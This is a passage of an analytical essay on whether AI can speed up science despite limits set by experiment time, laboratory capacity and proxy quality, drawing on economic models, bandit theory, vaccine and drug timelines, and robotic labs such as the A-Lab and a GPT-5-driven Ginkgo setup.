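Prices would push in this direction. In Jones's model, a laboratory uses a machine for a task only when the machine gets more done per dollar than a person. It would not use a robot that costs five times as much per hour as a technician but works only twice as fast. But Jones said in his San Francisco talk that money flows to whatever is hard to do. If technicians became the last bottleneck, their wages would rise, and robots that had been too expensive would become worth using.

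Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, offer some historical support for this view. They estimate that in the American economy, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. On their account, automating a task helps mainly because the task then improves at the machines' pace. At 3 points a year, it takes about 23 years for a newly automated task to become twice as productive as it would have been if people still did it. The reply therefore holds only if laboratory robots improve much faster than machines usually have.

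Charles Jones also disagrees with the optimists about timing. He accepts that AI and robots could automate what he calls weak links, the tasks that hold everything else back. But *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that growth speeds up only after the vast majority of them have been automated, which delays the large gains. According to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to one of Jones's talks, his fastest scenario has the economy growing 13 percent a year by 2040. The blogger expects automation to come sooner than Jones does, and therefore predicts growth of at least 30 percent by then. Either figure would be far above the long-run American average, so the two disagree more about when the bottlenecks will be overcome than about whether they can be.

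Full automation would also do less by itself than the reply suggests. In Benjamin Jones's example, handing every remaining task to machines no better than today's makes research 2.25 times as fast. After that, progress rises in proportion to the machines' average output per dollar, with the least productive machines weighted most heavily. If AI made half of all tasks free and instant while the physical half cost as much as machine work does now, research could be at most nine times as fast as it is today. Exceeding that limit requires cheaper furnaces, instruments and robots, which robots that build other robots might provide.

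Because everything in the model is measured in money, a modeled laboratory can always get more of a task done by buying more machines. A second furnace doubles the number of pellets the battery team can fire, but each pellet still has to spend two days in the furnace.

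## The view that better experiments matter more than more laboratories

The battery team could look for a faster test instead of buying more furnaces. Suppose a thin film of the ceramic takes an hour to fire and conducts about as well as a full pellet of the same recipe. The team could then screen all 200 recipes on films and fire pellets only for the best few. People who hold the "experiment better" view expect highly capable AI to find many shortcuts like this, so that each discovery takes fewer or quicker experiments.

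### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei gave the best-known account of this view in October 2024. Economists talk about the marginal return to labor or land, the extra output from adding a little more of it. Amodei thinks we should ask about the marginal return to intelligence in the same way: "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" He lists five factors that limit how much intelligence helps and suggests ways around most of them.

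| Limiting factor | Example | Possible way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace | Tests on cells that replace tests on animals |
| Need for data | Physicists have more theories than accelerator data can tell apart | Building a bigger accelerator sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | Better measuring tools, though they help little with chaos |
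| Constraints from humans | Legal requirements for clinical trials | A better trial system |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

Amodei expects these factors to limit AI heavily at first and less later, as it finds ways around them. In Benjamin Jones's model, this would mean that AI gradually replaces tasks that need scarce equipment with tasks that don't. He therefore rejects both the idea that AI would transform the world within days and the idea that intelligence beyond the human level would add very little.

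### The case from biology's tools

His main evidence is that a few major discoveries, usually tools or techniques, drive much of the progress in biology. He estimates that researchers make about one a year, and that together these discoveries arguably drive more than half of all progress. His examples include CRISPR gene editing, genome sequencing, new kinds of microscope, and a way of making neurons fire by shining light on them. He thinks that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

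He gives several reasons. A small number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the projects were cheap or began as afterthoughts. Some of the discoveries could have come years earlier. Most also don't depend on one another, so AI systems could work on many at once.

Amodei concludes that biology could make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He is much more doubtful about 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others and too many things would have to work the first time.

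The evidence for this view is suggestive, but it has gaps. People who make several major discoveries often have better laboratories as well as better ideas. CRISPR, Amodei's main example of a late discovery, is also less clear than he suggests. He writes that biologists had known about this bacterial immune system since the 1980s and took another 25 years to see its use, but most of that time went into finding out what the system was. In 1987 they had noticed some strange repeated DNA without knowing what it did. Three groups worked out in 2005 that it probably protected bacteria from viruses, an experiment confirmed this in 2007, and by 2012 researchers had made it into a programmable tool for cutting DNA. The 2005 step does support Amodei, since the groups found the answer by searching databases of DNA that other people had sequenced.

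### Ways to need fewer experiments

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a 2025 book that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, give a longer list of shortcuts in the book's online supplement. On the page *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they accept that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results, but argue that thinking can often replace experiments or make them more useful.

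One way is to get more out of old data. Einstein's general theory of relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about since 1859. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful thinkers could tell the theory was right before astronomers tested it during the 1919 eclipse.

Another approach is to find a faster test that is about as reliable. A civilization with satellites could have tested Einstein's theory in less than a day by comparing clocks in orbit with clocks on the ground, though it would first have had to build rockets.

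Many weak tests can also replace one strong test. If a quick test identifies the better of two recipes 70 percent of the time, the majority result of 15 such tests is right 95 percent of the time. This works only if the tests' errors are independent, because 15 tests that all share the same flaw are no better than one.

An experimenter can also run many tests together and separate the results by analysis. McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* describes SeqFISH, a method that locates molecules inside single cells. Researchers label the molecules with fluorescent probes, photograph the cell, and repeat both steps several times. Each kind of molecule lights up in its own sequence of colors, which serves as a barcode. With ten colors, four rounds would give 10,000 possible barcodes, and the method can in fact detect up to 10,000 genes at once.

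Finally, engineers can sometimes build something that works whichever theory is true. Some of the engineers who launched a GPS test satellite in 1977 doubted Einstein's prediction that its clock would run fast, so they fitted a circuit that could correct the clock on command. They left the circuit off for about three weeks, and the clock gained about 38 microseconds a day, as predicted. They then switched the correction on. This approach gets expensive when there are many possibilities, or when each needs a different machine.

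Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project as a case of people noticing bottlenecks and removing them. It finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with improved methods and equipment. But they also relied on large sequencing centers full of new machines, so the project is evidence for building more as well as for experimenting better.

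### How much AI can get from old data

Researchers have begun to test whether AI can make discoveries from old data. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an Einstein-style breakthrough?") (Zhang, 2026) summarizes several attempts reported in *Nature*. In one, an independent researcher trained a language model only on text from before 1900 and gave it observations that had led physicists to quantum theory and relativity. The model once produced the idea that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the concept of the photon, but it failed most of the time.

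In another experiment, the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model data on simulated planets that obeyed Newton's laws. The model produced a different wrong law of gravity for each planetary system, instead of the one law it should have found.

Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models can find patterns and derive consequences, but are inherently unable to invent the new premises that a theory like Einstein's starts from.

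That conclusion seems too strong. A model trained only on text from before 1900 has far less to learn from than a leading current model, so its failures are little evidence of what the best systems can do. In May 2026 an AI system disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier, and Mullainathan called the result a real conceptual advance, according to Zhang. But mathematicians don't need measurements, whereas the answer to a question about a new battery ceramic may not be in the old data, because nobody has made the material.

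AI can also replace some experiments with predictions. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts protein shapes well enough that biologists no longer need to work out some of them in the laboratory. It learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over five decades. In *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops*, Malina would like a similar tool to predict whether a given cell can make a given protein, which now takes weeks to test. To train one, the nonprofit Align to Innovate plans to collect measurements on more than a million proteins, each in several kinds of microbe.

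### McCarty's levers

Niko McCarty, a founding editor of the magazine Asimov Press, wrote his essay as a reply to Amodei. He shares Amodei's hopes but thinks biology first needs faster experiments and better measurements, partly because AI can't learn how cells work from existing data. Biologists often can't predict something as simple as whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in the bacterium *E. coli*, so they have to test it.

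Much of the delay comes from routine steps. Most experiments in molecular biology require copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, which takes up to a week. Part of that time is spent growing *E. coli*, which divides about every 20 minutes, while another bacterium, *Vibrio natriegens*, divides every 9.4 minutes. McCarty estimates that faster bacteria, or a method that needs no bacteria, could save a day or two. If a project consists of ten week-long experiments that must be done one after another, extra laboratories can't shorten it, but saving two days on each experiment would cut it from 70 days to 50.

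Cheaper materials would help too. The price of making DNA fell from about $20 per letter in 2000 to about 10 cents, but has not fallen since 2020. McCarty thinks another hundredfold drop would be one of the best ways to speed up experiments, because so many of them use DNA.

He wants measurement tools that follow many kinds of molecule in a living cell over time. Most current methods kill the cell and give a single snapshot. Without better data, he argues, nobody can build a "virtual cell", a computer model accurate enough to replace many experiments on real cells.

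McCarty doesn't think these improvements need AI, although AI would probably speed them up. He is also cautious about automation. He quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out that a project kept failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. To find the cause, a robot would have had to notice an oily residue that nobody had told it to look for.

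### Whether the substitute test can be trusted

Most of these shortcuts rely on a proxy, something quick to measure that stands in for what people care about. The battery team's film is a proxy for the pellet, which is itself a proxy for a working battery.

In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) modeled how much the quality of a proxy matters in drug discovery. They measured quality by the correlation between a drug's score on the proxy and its real outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Over much of the range they studied, raising the correlation by 0.1 helped more than testing ten times as many drugs.

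A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose a team tests N candidates and picks the one with the highest score. If scores and real outcomes both follow bell curves, then

expected quality of the pick = r × m(N)

where r is the correlation and m(N) is the average highest value among N random draws from a standard bell curve. The table gives the result in standard deviations above the average candidate.

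| Correlation | 100 candidates | 1,000 candidates | 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.54 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.62 | 1.93 |
| 0.6 | 1.50 | 1.94 | 2.31 |
| 0.9 | 2.26 | 2.92 | 3.47 |

With 1,000 candidates, raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 helps more than testing 10,000 candidates at 0.4. To match 1,000 candidates at 0.6, the team would need to test about a million at 0.4.

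This supports Amodei and McCarty, and the history of drug discovery offers some support too. During the 1980s and 1990s, new methods let each chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year. Yet the cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010. Scannell and Bosley suspect that companies were running more and more tests on worse proxies. Stricter regulators and competition from older drugs could also explain part of the increase.

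In their model, using many weak tests also has limited benefit. In one case, a tenth of the candidates are good and each test passes the top tenth. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome finds one good drug for every 14 candidates screened. Three tests in a row, with correlations of 0.6 with the outcome and with one another, find one for every 70. A second test can even make decisions worse if it mostly repeats the first and predicts the real outcome poorly.

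It is difficult to measure how well a proxy predicts the real test. To tell a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.4 with 95 percent confidence, a team needs results from both the proxy and the real test for about 250 candidates. That is a large but manageable project for battery recipes, but for drugs it could mean 250 clinical trials.

A company could reduce this cost by trying a new laboratory test on drugs whose clinical results are already known. But this works best for diseases where some drugs have succeeded. Scannell and Bosley suggest that diseases with good proxies tend to get good treatments and researchers then move on, so the unsolved diseases often have poor proxies and few successful drugs to check a new test against.

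Amodei thinks reliable biological markers of aging might be the most important thing needed to extend human life, because trials could then measure the marker instead of waiting decades to see how long people live. But checking that a marker predicts lifespan normally takes those same decades, unless someone has stored blood samples from people whose lifespans are now known. Even then, a drug might change the marker without slowing aging. In the late 1980s, doctors tested drugs for irregular heartbeats in people who had had heart attacks, expecting the drugs to prevent deaths. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but the patients who took them died at more than twice the rate of those who took a placebo.

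### How many laboratories it would save

Choosing experiments well can let one laboratory do the work of several. Adesiji and colleagues reviewed studies that compared ways of choosing experiments in materials science and chemistry. Software that chose the experiments typically reached a given result with a sixth as many experiments as a simpler method, although the reduction ranged from 1.3-fold to 100-fold.

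However, most of the comparisons were with random choice, and chemists don't choose at random. In one study, 50 expert chemists and a program each tried to improve the yield of a reaction. The chemists did better over the first five experiments, but the program had overtaken them by the fifteenth. It found the best conditions within 50 experiments, and none of the chemists did. In a simpler problem with only a temperature to adjust, experts needed 13 or 14 tries and the program needed ten. The advantage also shrinks as a team tests more of the possibilities, since the order matters less if the team will eventually test nearly all of them.

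Accurate predictions can save even more. *DrugGym*, a simulation of drug discovery, let each program make up to 200 molecules. Without a computer model to score molecules before testing, 7 percent of programs succeeded. When the model scored 20 molecules for every one tested, 73 percent did. A company without the model would have to run about 18 independent programs to have the same chance of at least one success. The model's accuracy was an assumption of the simulation, and real chemists would have to establish it by experiment.

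These savings may not reduce demand for laboratories. In the table above, going from 1,000 candidates to 10,000 adds 0.24 to the quality of the pick when the correlation is 0.4, and 0.55 when it is 0.9. Better proxies therefore make extra capacity more valuable. Cheaper experiments can also increase demand. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021, and laboratories now sequence far more DNA than they did in 2001.

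If AI can predict most routine results, fewer laboratories need to produce them, and more can build instruments, check proxies and collect data to train the next predictors. Testing Align to Innovate's million proteins would take a lot of laboratory work, but other teams could skip many of the same tests once a good predictor exists.

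## Waiting time that more laboratories cannot remove

Better proxies and predictors can shorten some experiments and make others unnecessary. The remaining experiments still take time, and many can't start until others have finished. The case for building more laboratories depends on how much of this waiting they can remove.

### The shortest time a project can take

Capacity and dependent rounds both limit how fast a project can finish. If it needs N experiments of d weeks each, in R dependent rounds, and the laboratory has P places for them, such as cages or furnaces, then

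total time ≥ the larger of N × d ÷ P and R × d

Take 10,000 two-week experiments in 20 dependent rounds of 500.

| Places | All work ÷ capacity | Rounds × length | Time needed | Places in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 weeks | 40 weeks | 200 weeks | 100% |
| 250 | 80 weeks | 40 weeks | 80 weeks | 100% |
| 500 | 40 weeks | 40 weeks | 40 weeks | 100% |
| 5,000 | 4 weeks | 40 weeks | 40 weeks | 10% |
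| 50,000 | 0.4 weeks | 40 weeks | 40 weeks | 1% |

Expanding the laboratory from 100 places to 500 saves 160 weeks. Expanding it further to 50,000 saves no more time, because 500 places can already hold a whole round of experiments at once. From then on, only fewer rounds or shorter experiments can shorten the wait.

A real project can take somewhat longer than the formula gives. With 300 places, each round of 500 needs two shifts, so the project takes 80 weeks instead of 67. But if all the experiments take the same time, the total is never more than the sum of the two limits.

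The 40-week minimum applies to a single project. A laboratory with 50,000 places could run 100 such projects at once and finish them all in week 40, which would greatly help a company with 100 good ideas.

Extra projects can also bring the first success sooner if the number of rounds needed depends on luck. Suppose each round has a 5 percent chance of success, regardless of earlier results. One team then needs 20 rounds on average, but if 100 teams follow independent leads, the chance that at least one succeeds in the first round is over 99 percent. Adding teams helps here because the rounds don't depend on one another. The floor on waiting time matters when each round teaches the team something it needs for the next.

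### Starting later rounds early

A laboratory with spare capacity can start later tests before it knows which ones it will need. Suppose each test has ten possible outcomes, and each outcome calls for a different next test. To finish three rounds in the time of one, the laboratory has to run the first test, all ten possible second tests and all 100 possible third tests at once, for a total of 111 tests instead of 3.

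The table applies this to a chain of 20 two-week tests.

| Rounds run at once | Places needed | Total tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 40 weeks |
| 2 | 11 | 110 | 20 weeks |
| 4 | 1,111 | 5,555 | 10 weeks |
| 5 | 11,111 | 44,444 | 8 weeks |
| 10 | 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 4 weeks |

Each extra round requires about ten times as many places. Progress therefore rises only with the logarithm of capacity, as in the model that MacAskill and Moorhouse credit to Trammell.

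Good predictions greatly reduce the number of tests this requires. If an AI system predicts each outcome correctly 90 percent of the time, the laboratory can run the first test together with only the likeliest second and third tests. Three tests then complete 2.7 rounds on average. But an AI usually learns least from the results it can predict. Starting early works best for steps that a project has to go through anyway, such as confirming that a drug is as safe as expected.

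As with breeding mice, it doesn't work at all when a later test needs the physical product of an earlier one.

The number of extra tests needed to save rounds also depends on how much each result reveals about the other options. In *Searching, Sorting, and Cake Cutting in Rounds*, Brânzei, Paparas and Recker (2020) studied searches for one item among n. If the items are in order, like furnace temperatures, finding the right one in k rounds takes roughly k × n^(1/k) tests. For a million settings, that means about 20 tests one at a time, 126 in four rounds, 2,000 in two rounds, or a million in one. If the items have no order and testing one reveals nothing about the others, saving rounds at most doubles the expected number of tests, from n/2 when testing one at a time to n when testing everything at once. A laboratory looking for the one recipe in 200 that works could therefore test all 200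 in a single round, compared with an average of about 100 tests one at a time.

For some searches, even a vast number of parallel tests gives no advantage. Balkanski and Singer (2018), in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization*, proved this for finding the lowest point of certain bowl-shaped surfaces. The variables are arranged in blocks, and tests reveal almost nothing about one block until the searcher has worked out the blocks before it. Halving the error takes about four times as many rounds, just as it does with one test per round. But they designed these surfaces to be as hard as possible, and the proof needs an enormous number of variables. Even with a million variables, it covers only about ten rounds. A battery recipe might have a dozen variables, so the theorem is weak evidence about most laboratories.

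### When a few large rounds are enough

Statisticians have studied a more encouraging case, the multi-armed bandit problem. For example, a doctor has two treatments and doesn't know which is better. Trying both helps the doctor find out, but some patients get the worse treatment in the meantime. Ideally the doctor would adjust the choice of treatment after every patient, but results take months, so doctors treat patients in batches and adjust between batches.

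Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015) asked in *Batched bandit problems* how much this worsens results. Their method splits each batch evenly between two treatments until one is clearly ahead at the end of a batch, and everyone after that gets that treatment. If neither is clearly ahead before the last batch, everyone in it gets the treatment with the better average so far.

Loss here means how much less total benefit patients get than if everyone had received the better treatment from the start. The table shows how the worst-case loss grows with the number of patients, T, leaving out constants and slowly growing factors.

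| Batches | Loss grows as | With 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | 10,000 |
| 2 | T^(2/3) | 464 |
| 3 | T^(4/7) | 193 |
| 4 | T^(8/15) | 136 |
| 5 | T^(16/31) | 116 |
| Adjusting after every patient | T^(1/2) | 100 |

Five batches do nearly as well as 10,000 separate decisions, but only if each batch is larger than the last. With three batches, the first might have about 200 patients and the second about 2,500. A small first batch is enough to detect a large difference between the treatments, and the larger batches are needed only when the difference is small. Five equal batches do much worse, with a loss of around 2,000, because the first 2,000 patients are split between the treatments even if one is obviously better.

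Perchet and colleagues describe a study that checks patients six months after treatment. It would take a year and a half with their batch sizes, while a standard method that adjusts more often could need 56 batches, or 28 years. The standard method usually performed somewhat better in their simulations, though in some of them using five batches worked better than using about 50.

In *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019), Gao, Han and colleagues showed that a few batches are also enough with more than two treatments, and that choosing the batch sizes as results come in hardly helps. *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025) covers cases where the best treatment depends on the patient. There too, batching unavoidably worsens results only when the number of batches is very small.

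A laboratory usually has a different goal, which is to find the best recipe with few tests, even if it tests bad recipes along the way. Tuynman and Degenne (2025), in *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration*, showed that the number of batches this takes grows roughly with the logarithm of the problem's difficulty. If the two best recipes are ten times closer in quality, telling them apart takes about 100 times as many tests but only a few more batches. In a worked case from *Feedback Rounds and Query Costs in Sparse Product Pure Exploration* (2026), a single batch requires about 6.5 times as many tests as adjusting freely between tests, two batches require about 1.9 times as many, and three require about the same number, apart from constant factors.

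Practical tests of batching show a modest penalty too. In *tidyHEBO*, Zhukov, Shaburova and Antonets (2026) tried their experiment-planning software on 19 benchmark tasks. They let it request up to 2, 4, 8 or 16 tests at a time instead of one, with the same total number of tests. A measure of the gap between the best result so far and the ideal grew by 9, 10, 25 and 34 percent respectively. A team with slow experiments would probably accept a 34 percent penalty to avoid most of the waiting.

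These results favor building more laboratories, because large rounds need many places. Suppose the 10,000 experiments in the earlier example compare a fixed list of recipes, and the team can reorganize them into four growing rounds. The experiments would take eight weeks with 10,000 places but still at least 40 weeks with 500, because reorganizing them doesn't reduce the total work.

The important assumption in a bandit problem is that the list of treatments is fixed. The doctor knows every treatment at the start and is unsure only how good each one is. Screening recipes and comparing doses work this way, but much research doesn't, because researchers often think of an experiment only after seeing an earlier result. If AI systems could list the plausible next steps in advance, more research would look like a bandit problem, though the laboratory would still have to wait for any materials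 the later steps need.

### How long the experiments themselves take

The other part of the floor is d, the length of a single round. In biology, d often depends on how fast cells divide, which extra incubators do not change. Growing a million cells from one takes 20 doublings. By McCarty's figures, that takes just under seven hours for the bacterium *E. coli* and about 20 days for human cells.

Regulators set other durations. Drug-testing guidelines from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which regulators in many countries follow, generally call for long-term toxicity studies of six months in rodents and nine months in another species. The standard test of whether a drug causes cancer in rats takes two years. These periods have a biological basis, since some harms appear only after long exposure, but a committee chose the exact lengths.

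Aging tests are similar. Before selling a drug, a company has to show that it won't break down on the shelf. According to The FDA Group, a consulting firm, the ICH's draft guideline called for 12 months of ordinary storage data for new synthetic drugs, plus six months of accelerated data. MasterControl, a software company, lists the usual temperatures as 25 °C for ordinary storage and 40 °C for accelerated. By a common rule of thumb, chemical reactions go twice as fast for every 10 °C of warming, so six months at 40 °C ages a drug about as much as 17 months at 25 °C. The rule fails if the heat causes damage that would never happen at room temperature, which is a good reason to require both tests.

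| Experiment | Usual duration | What sets it | Faster proxy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing bacteria | *E. coli* doubles in 20 minutes | Biology | Yes, *Vibrio natriegens* doubles in 9.4 minutes | McCarty |
| Growing human cells | About a day per doubling | Biology | Partly, yeast or bacteria for processes they share with human cells | McCarty |
| Animal studies | Months or more | Biology | Partly, tests on cells | Amodei |
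| Long-term toxicity | 6 to 9 months, or 2 years for cancer in rats | Regulation, with a biological basis | Partly, 6-month cancer tests in specially bred mice | ICH guidelines |
| Aging of a stored drug | 12 months of data | Regulation, though physics and chemistry set the rate of decay | Yes, 6 months at 40 °C, but regulators want both | The FDA Group, MasterControl |
| Survival in cancer trials | Often 1 or 3 years | Biology and regulation | Partly, whether tumors shrink | Perchet and colleagues |

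The total time can be shorter than the sum of these durations, because a company can run many of the tests at the same time. Collecting a year of storage data adds no time if the drug is in a year-long clinical trial anyway. But if a late test fails, the company may have to repeat months of work.

Many materials experiments can go only as fast as heat and molecules spread through a sample. Smaller samples can shorten the wait, because diffusion takes much less time over short distances.

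### COVID-19 vaccines

The fastest vaccine projects in history saved most of their time by overlapping steps. Scientists in China published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020. Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer on March 16, and on July 27 both Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech began trials that would enroll tens of thousands of people. Pfizer–BioNTech announced on November 9 that its vaccine worked. Britain authorized it on December 2, and the United States on December 11.

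Normally a company finishes one phase of testing, studies the results and raises money before starting the next phase. Pfizer and BioNTech combined the phases into one continuous study. Manufacturers started making doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked, with governments carrying much of the financial risk. Regulators reviewed data as it arrived. Making doses early meant starting a later round based on a prediction, and a wrong prediction would have left large stocks of useless vaccine.

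Having many volunteers also saved time. A vaccine trial has to wait until enough volunteers catch the disease, and Pfizer–BioNTech's final analysis used 170 cases among more than 40,000 people. Twice as many volunteers would have produced 170 cases in about half the time. But extra volunteers could not shorten the three weeks between the two doses, or the two months of follow-up that American regulators wanted for at least half of the volunteers after the second dose.

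Amodei says the vaccines took nine months to approve and arguably should have taken about two. But three weeks between doses and two months of follow-up already add up to more than that. More laboratories and larger trials would not be enough to reach his figure, and regulators would also have to accept less evidence, or different evidence. The 2020 dates also leave out the years researchers had already spent developing mRNA vaccines and studying related coronaviruses.

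### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that its projects reach a candidate ready for preclinical testing in 12 to 18 months on average, compared with the usual two and a half to four years. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) quotes chief executive Alex Zhavoronkov telling reporters that after that, "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

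Insilico identified the protein at the end of 2019. It dosed the first patient in its Phase 3 trial on September 9, 2026, according to its press release that month, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*. In the release, the lead investigator estimates that approval will take three to four years if things go well. The plan that Proffitt described in July would take the full four years.

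| Step | Planned completion | Time | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enroll 320 patients | November 2028 | 26 months | More hospitals |
| Treat the last patient for 52 weeks and report results | December 2029 | 13 months | A faster measure of benefit |
| Apply for approval | March 2030 | 3 months | Faster preparation |
| Receive approval | September 2030 | 6 months | Faster review |

Over half of the wait comes from a shortage of capacity. Insilico expects to need about 50 hospitals, so each would enroll about one patient every four months. If 150 hospitals enrolled patients at the same rate, enrollment would take about nine months and the whole process would take 31 months. Finding patients that quickly could be difficult because the disease is uncommon and other companies want the same people for their own trials. Even if every patient joined on the first day, the process would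 still take 22 months.

On this schedule, the drug will take almost 11 years from the choice of protein to approval. If AI saved one to three years at the start, as the company's averages suggest, it shortened the whole process by roughly 10 to 20 percent.

Insilico is also removing a round by skipping Phase 2b in China, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. Companies often use that phase to confirm the best dose. Insilico had already compared three dosing schedules and a placebo in its Phase 2a trial, but that trial had only 71 patients and treated them for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 milliliters in the group that did best and fell by 20 in the placebo group. If that result was partly luck, or if the dose is wrong, the company may have to run another long trial and lose more time than it saved.

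Amodei expects better drugs to get through trials faster because their benefits are easier to see. A drug with twice the effect does need only about a quarter as many patients to prove it, which would cut enrollment from 26 months to six or seven at rentosertib's planned rate. He thinks that if each drug took about a year, with many drugs tested in parallel and a few tries each, biology could still make the 50 to 100 years of progress he predicts in five to ten years. But if each try took as long as rentosertib's Phase 3 program, there would be time for only two in a row in a decade.

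### Signs that serial time is shrinking

To tell whether serial time is falling, researchers could track how long projects of similar difficulty take to get from first experiment to working product, including projects that fail. A rise in the number of drugs or materials discovered each year wouldn't be enough, because running more projects in parallel would also cause it. If projects did get faster, explaining why would require knowing how many rounds each one took, how long each round lasted, and how much of that time samples spent waiting for a free machine.

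If enrollment for rentosertib finished a year early, that would show that trials had more capacity. Serial time itself would have fallen if regulators began approving drugs for lung scarring after 12-week trials instead of 52-week ones, and patients did as well on those drugs over several years. Storage tests could provide an earlier sign. The ICH published its final guideline on them on November 26, 2026, according to GMP Publishing, and applications over the next few years will show whether regulators accept less than 12 months of real-time data when a company has a good predictive model.

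## What robotic laboratories have achieved and what they cost

Self-driving laboratories should remove some of the waiting by working through the night, and several teams have now described theirs in enough detail to check how well this works. The number they usually advertise is experiments per day, but the output of a laboratory depends on three things:

useful results per day = experiments per day at full speed × share of time running × useful results per experiment

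If a laboratory can run 100 experiments a day, operates 60 percent of the time, and gets a useful result from one experiment in ten, it produces six useful results a day.

### The A-Lab

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California makes inorganic powders, including materials for batteries, so it is a close real-world equivalent of the battery laboratory in the earlier sections. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. Its operators give it a list of target materials, and software trained on about 24,000 publications suggests up to five recipes for each. One station weighs and mixes the powders. A robotic arm loads them into a furnace, and another takes the cooled samples to be ground up and X-rayed, which shows what has formed. If the target makes up less than half of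 the sample, the software works out which reactions went wrong and chooses a new recipe.

In 17 days the A-Lab tested 353 recipes, about 21 a day, and made 36 of its 57 targets. The team had first reported 41 out of 58, but corrected the paper after outside researchers questioned the data and whether the materials were new. About 30 percent of the recipes produced their target, but several recipes often produced the same target, so the A-Lab made about one target for every ten recipes. Thirty of the 36 came from recipes based on the publications, and only six depended on the software learning from its failures.

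Berkeley Lab advertises a capacity of 100 to 200 samples a day, or 50 to 100 times what a person can do. That implies about two a day for a person, so the 17-day run was roughly ten times as fast as one chemist. The run fell short of the advertised capacity partly because it used four furnaces, while the advertised figure assumes eight. The four furnaces had 32 places in total, so if the robots fired each furnace once a day, about a third of the places were empty. One likely reason is that recipes for the same target shared a furnace and a temperature, so a batch of five recipes would leave three of a furnace's eight places empty.

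Heating is also slow. A sample fired at 1,000 °C spends about seven hours in the furnace before it starts to cool.

The A-Lab took a lot of human work to build and still takes some to run. Planning began in 2020. From early 2022, the scientist Yan Zeng and ten students and postdocs spent a little over a year assembling it, and they had to invent some of the equipment. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, they attached a fake finger to one machine so the robots could start it. People still load the powders and clean the X-ray sample holders. When a rack jams or a sample spills at night, the work stops and an alert goes to a graduate student, who tries to fix the problem from bed using the laboratory's cameras.

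Over a year and a half, the average fault rate across the A-Lab's stations was 3.9 percent. If that means 3.9 percent of samples at each of the three stations, about 11 percent of samples have a fault at one or more of them. At the rate of the 17-day run, that would be two or three faults a day, which a student can handle. At 200 samples a day, there would be more than 20. A company with a hundred A-Labs would need much more reliable machines or a large night shift to fix faults.

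### GPT-5 and Ginkgo's robots

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks asked GPT-5, a general-purpose AI model, to find a cheaper way of making a fluorescent protein without living cells. The method mixes DNA with the contents of broken-up bacteria and many other ingredients, and the amount of each affects how much protein forms.

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how GPT-5 designed experiments on plastic plates with hundreds of tiny wells. Each plate tested 78 recipes four times. A program rejected any design that the robots could not carry out. Robots in Boston then filled the wells, kept the plates warm for about 20 hours and measured how brightly each well glowed. GPT-5 analyzed the results and designed the next round.

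The project ran six rounds over six months, using more than 580 plates to test about 36,000 recipes, or roughly 200 a day. The cheapest recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 percent less than the $698 for the best published recipe, which came from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford.

GPT-5 clearly did competent experimental work. Only two of the 480 plates it designed in the six main rounds had basic mistakes. But it is hard to tell how much of the saving was due to GPT-5. The biggest gain came in the fourth round, just after the team had improved the DNA and the bacterial extract, given the model internet access, and shown it the Stanford paper. Smith and colleagues report no comparison in which a chemist or a simpler program chose recipes for the same robots. And the $698 figure comes from the Stanford paper, not from a rerun at Ginkgo.

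People did much of the remaining work. Ginkgo's staff wrote the instructions for the robots, prepared and loaded the ingredients, and bought new ones that GPT-5 suggested. They also changed several ingredients that were interfering with the process or making the measurements unreliable.

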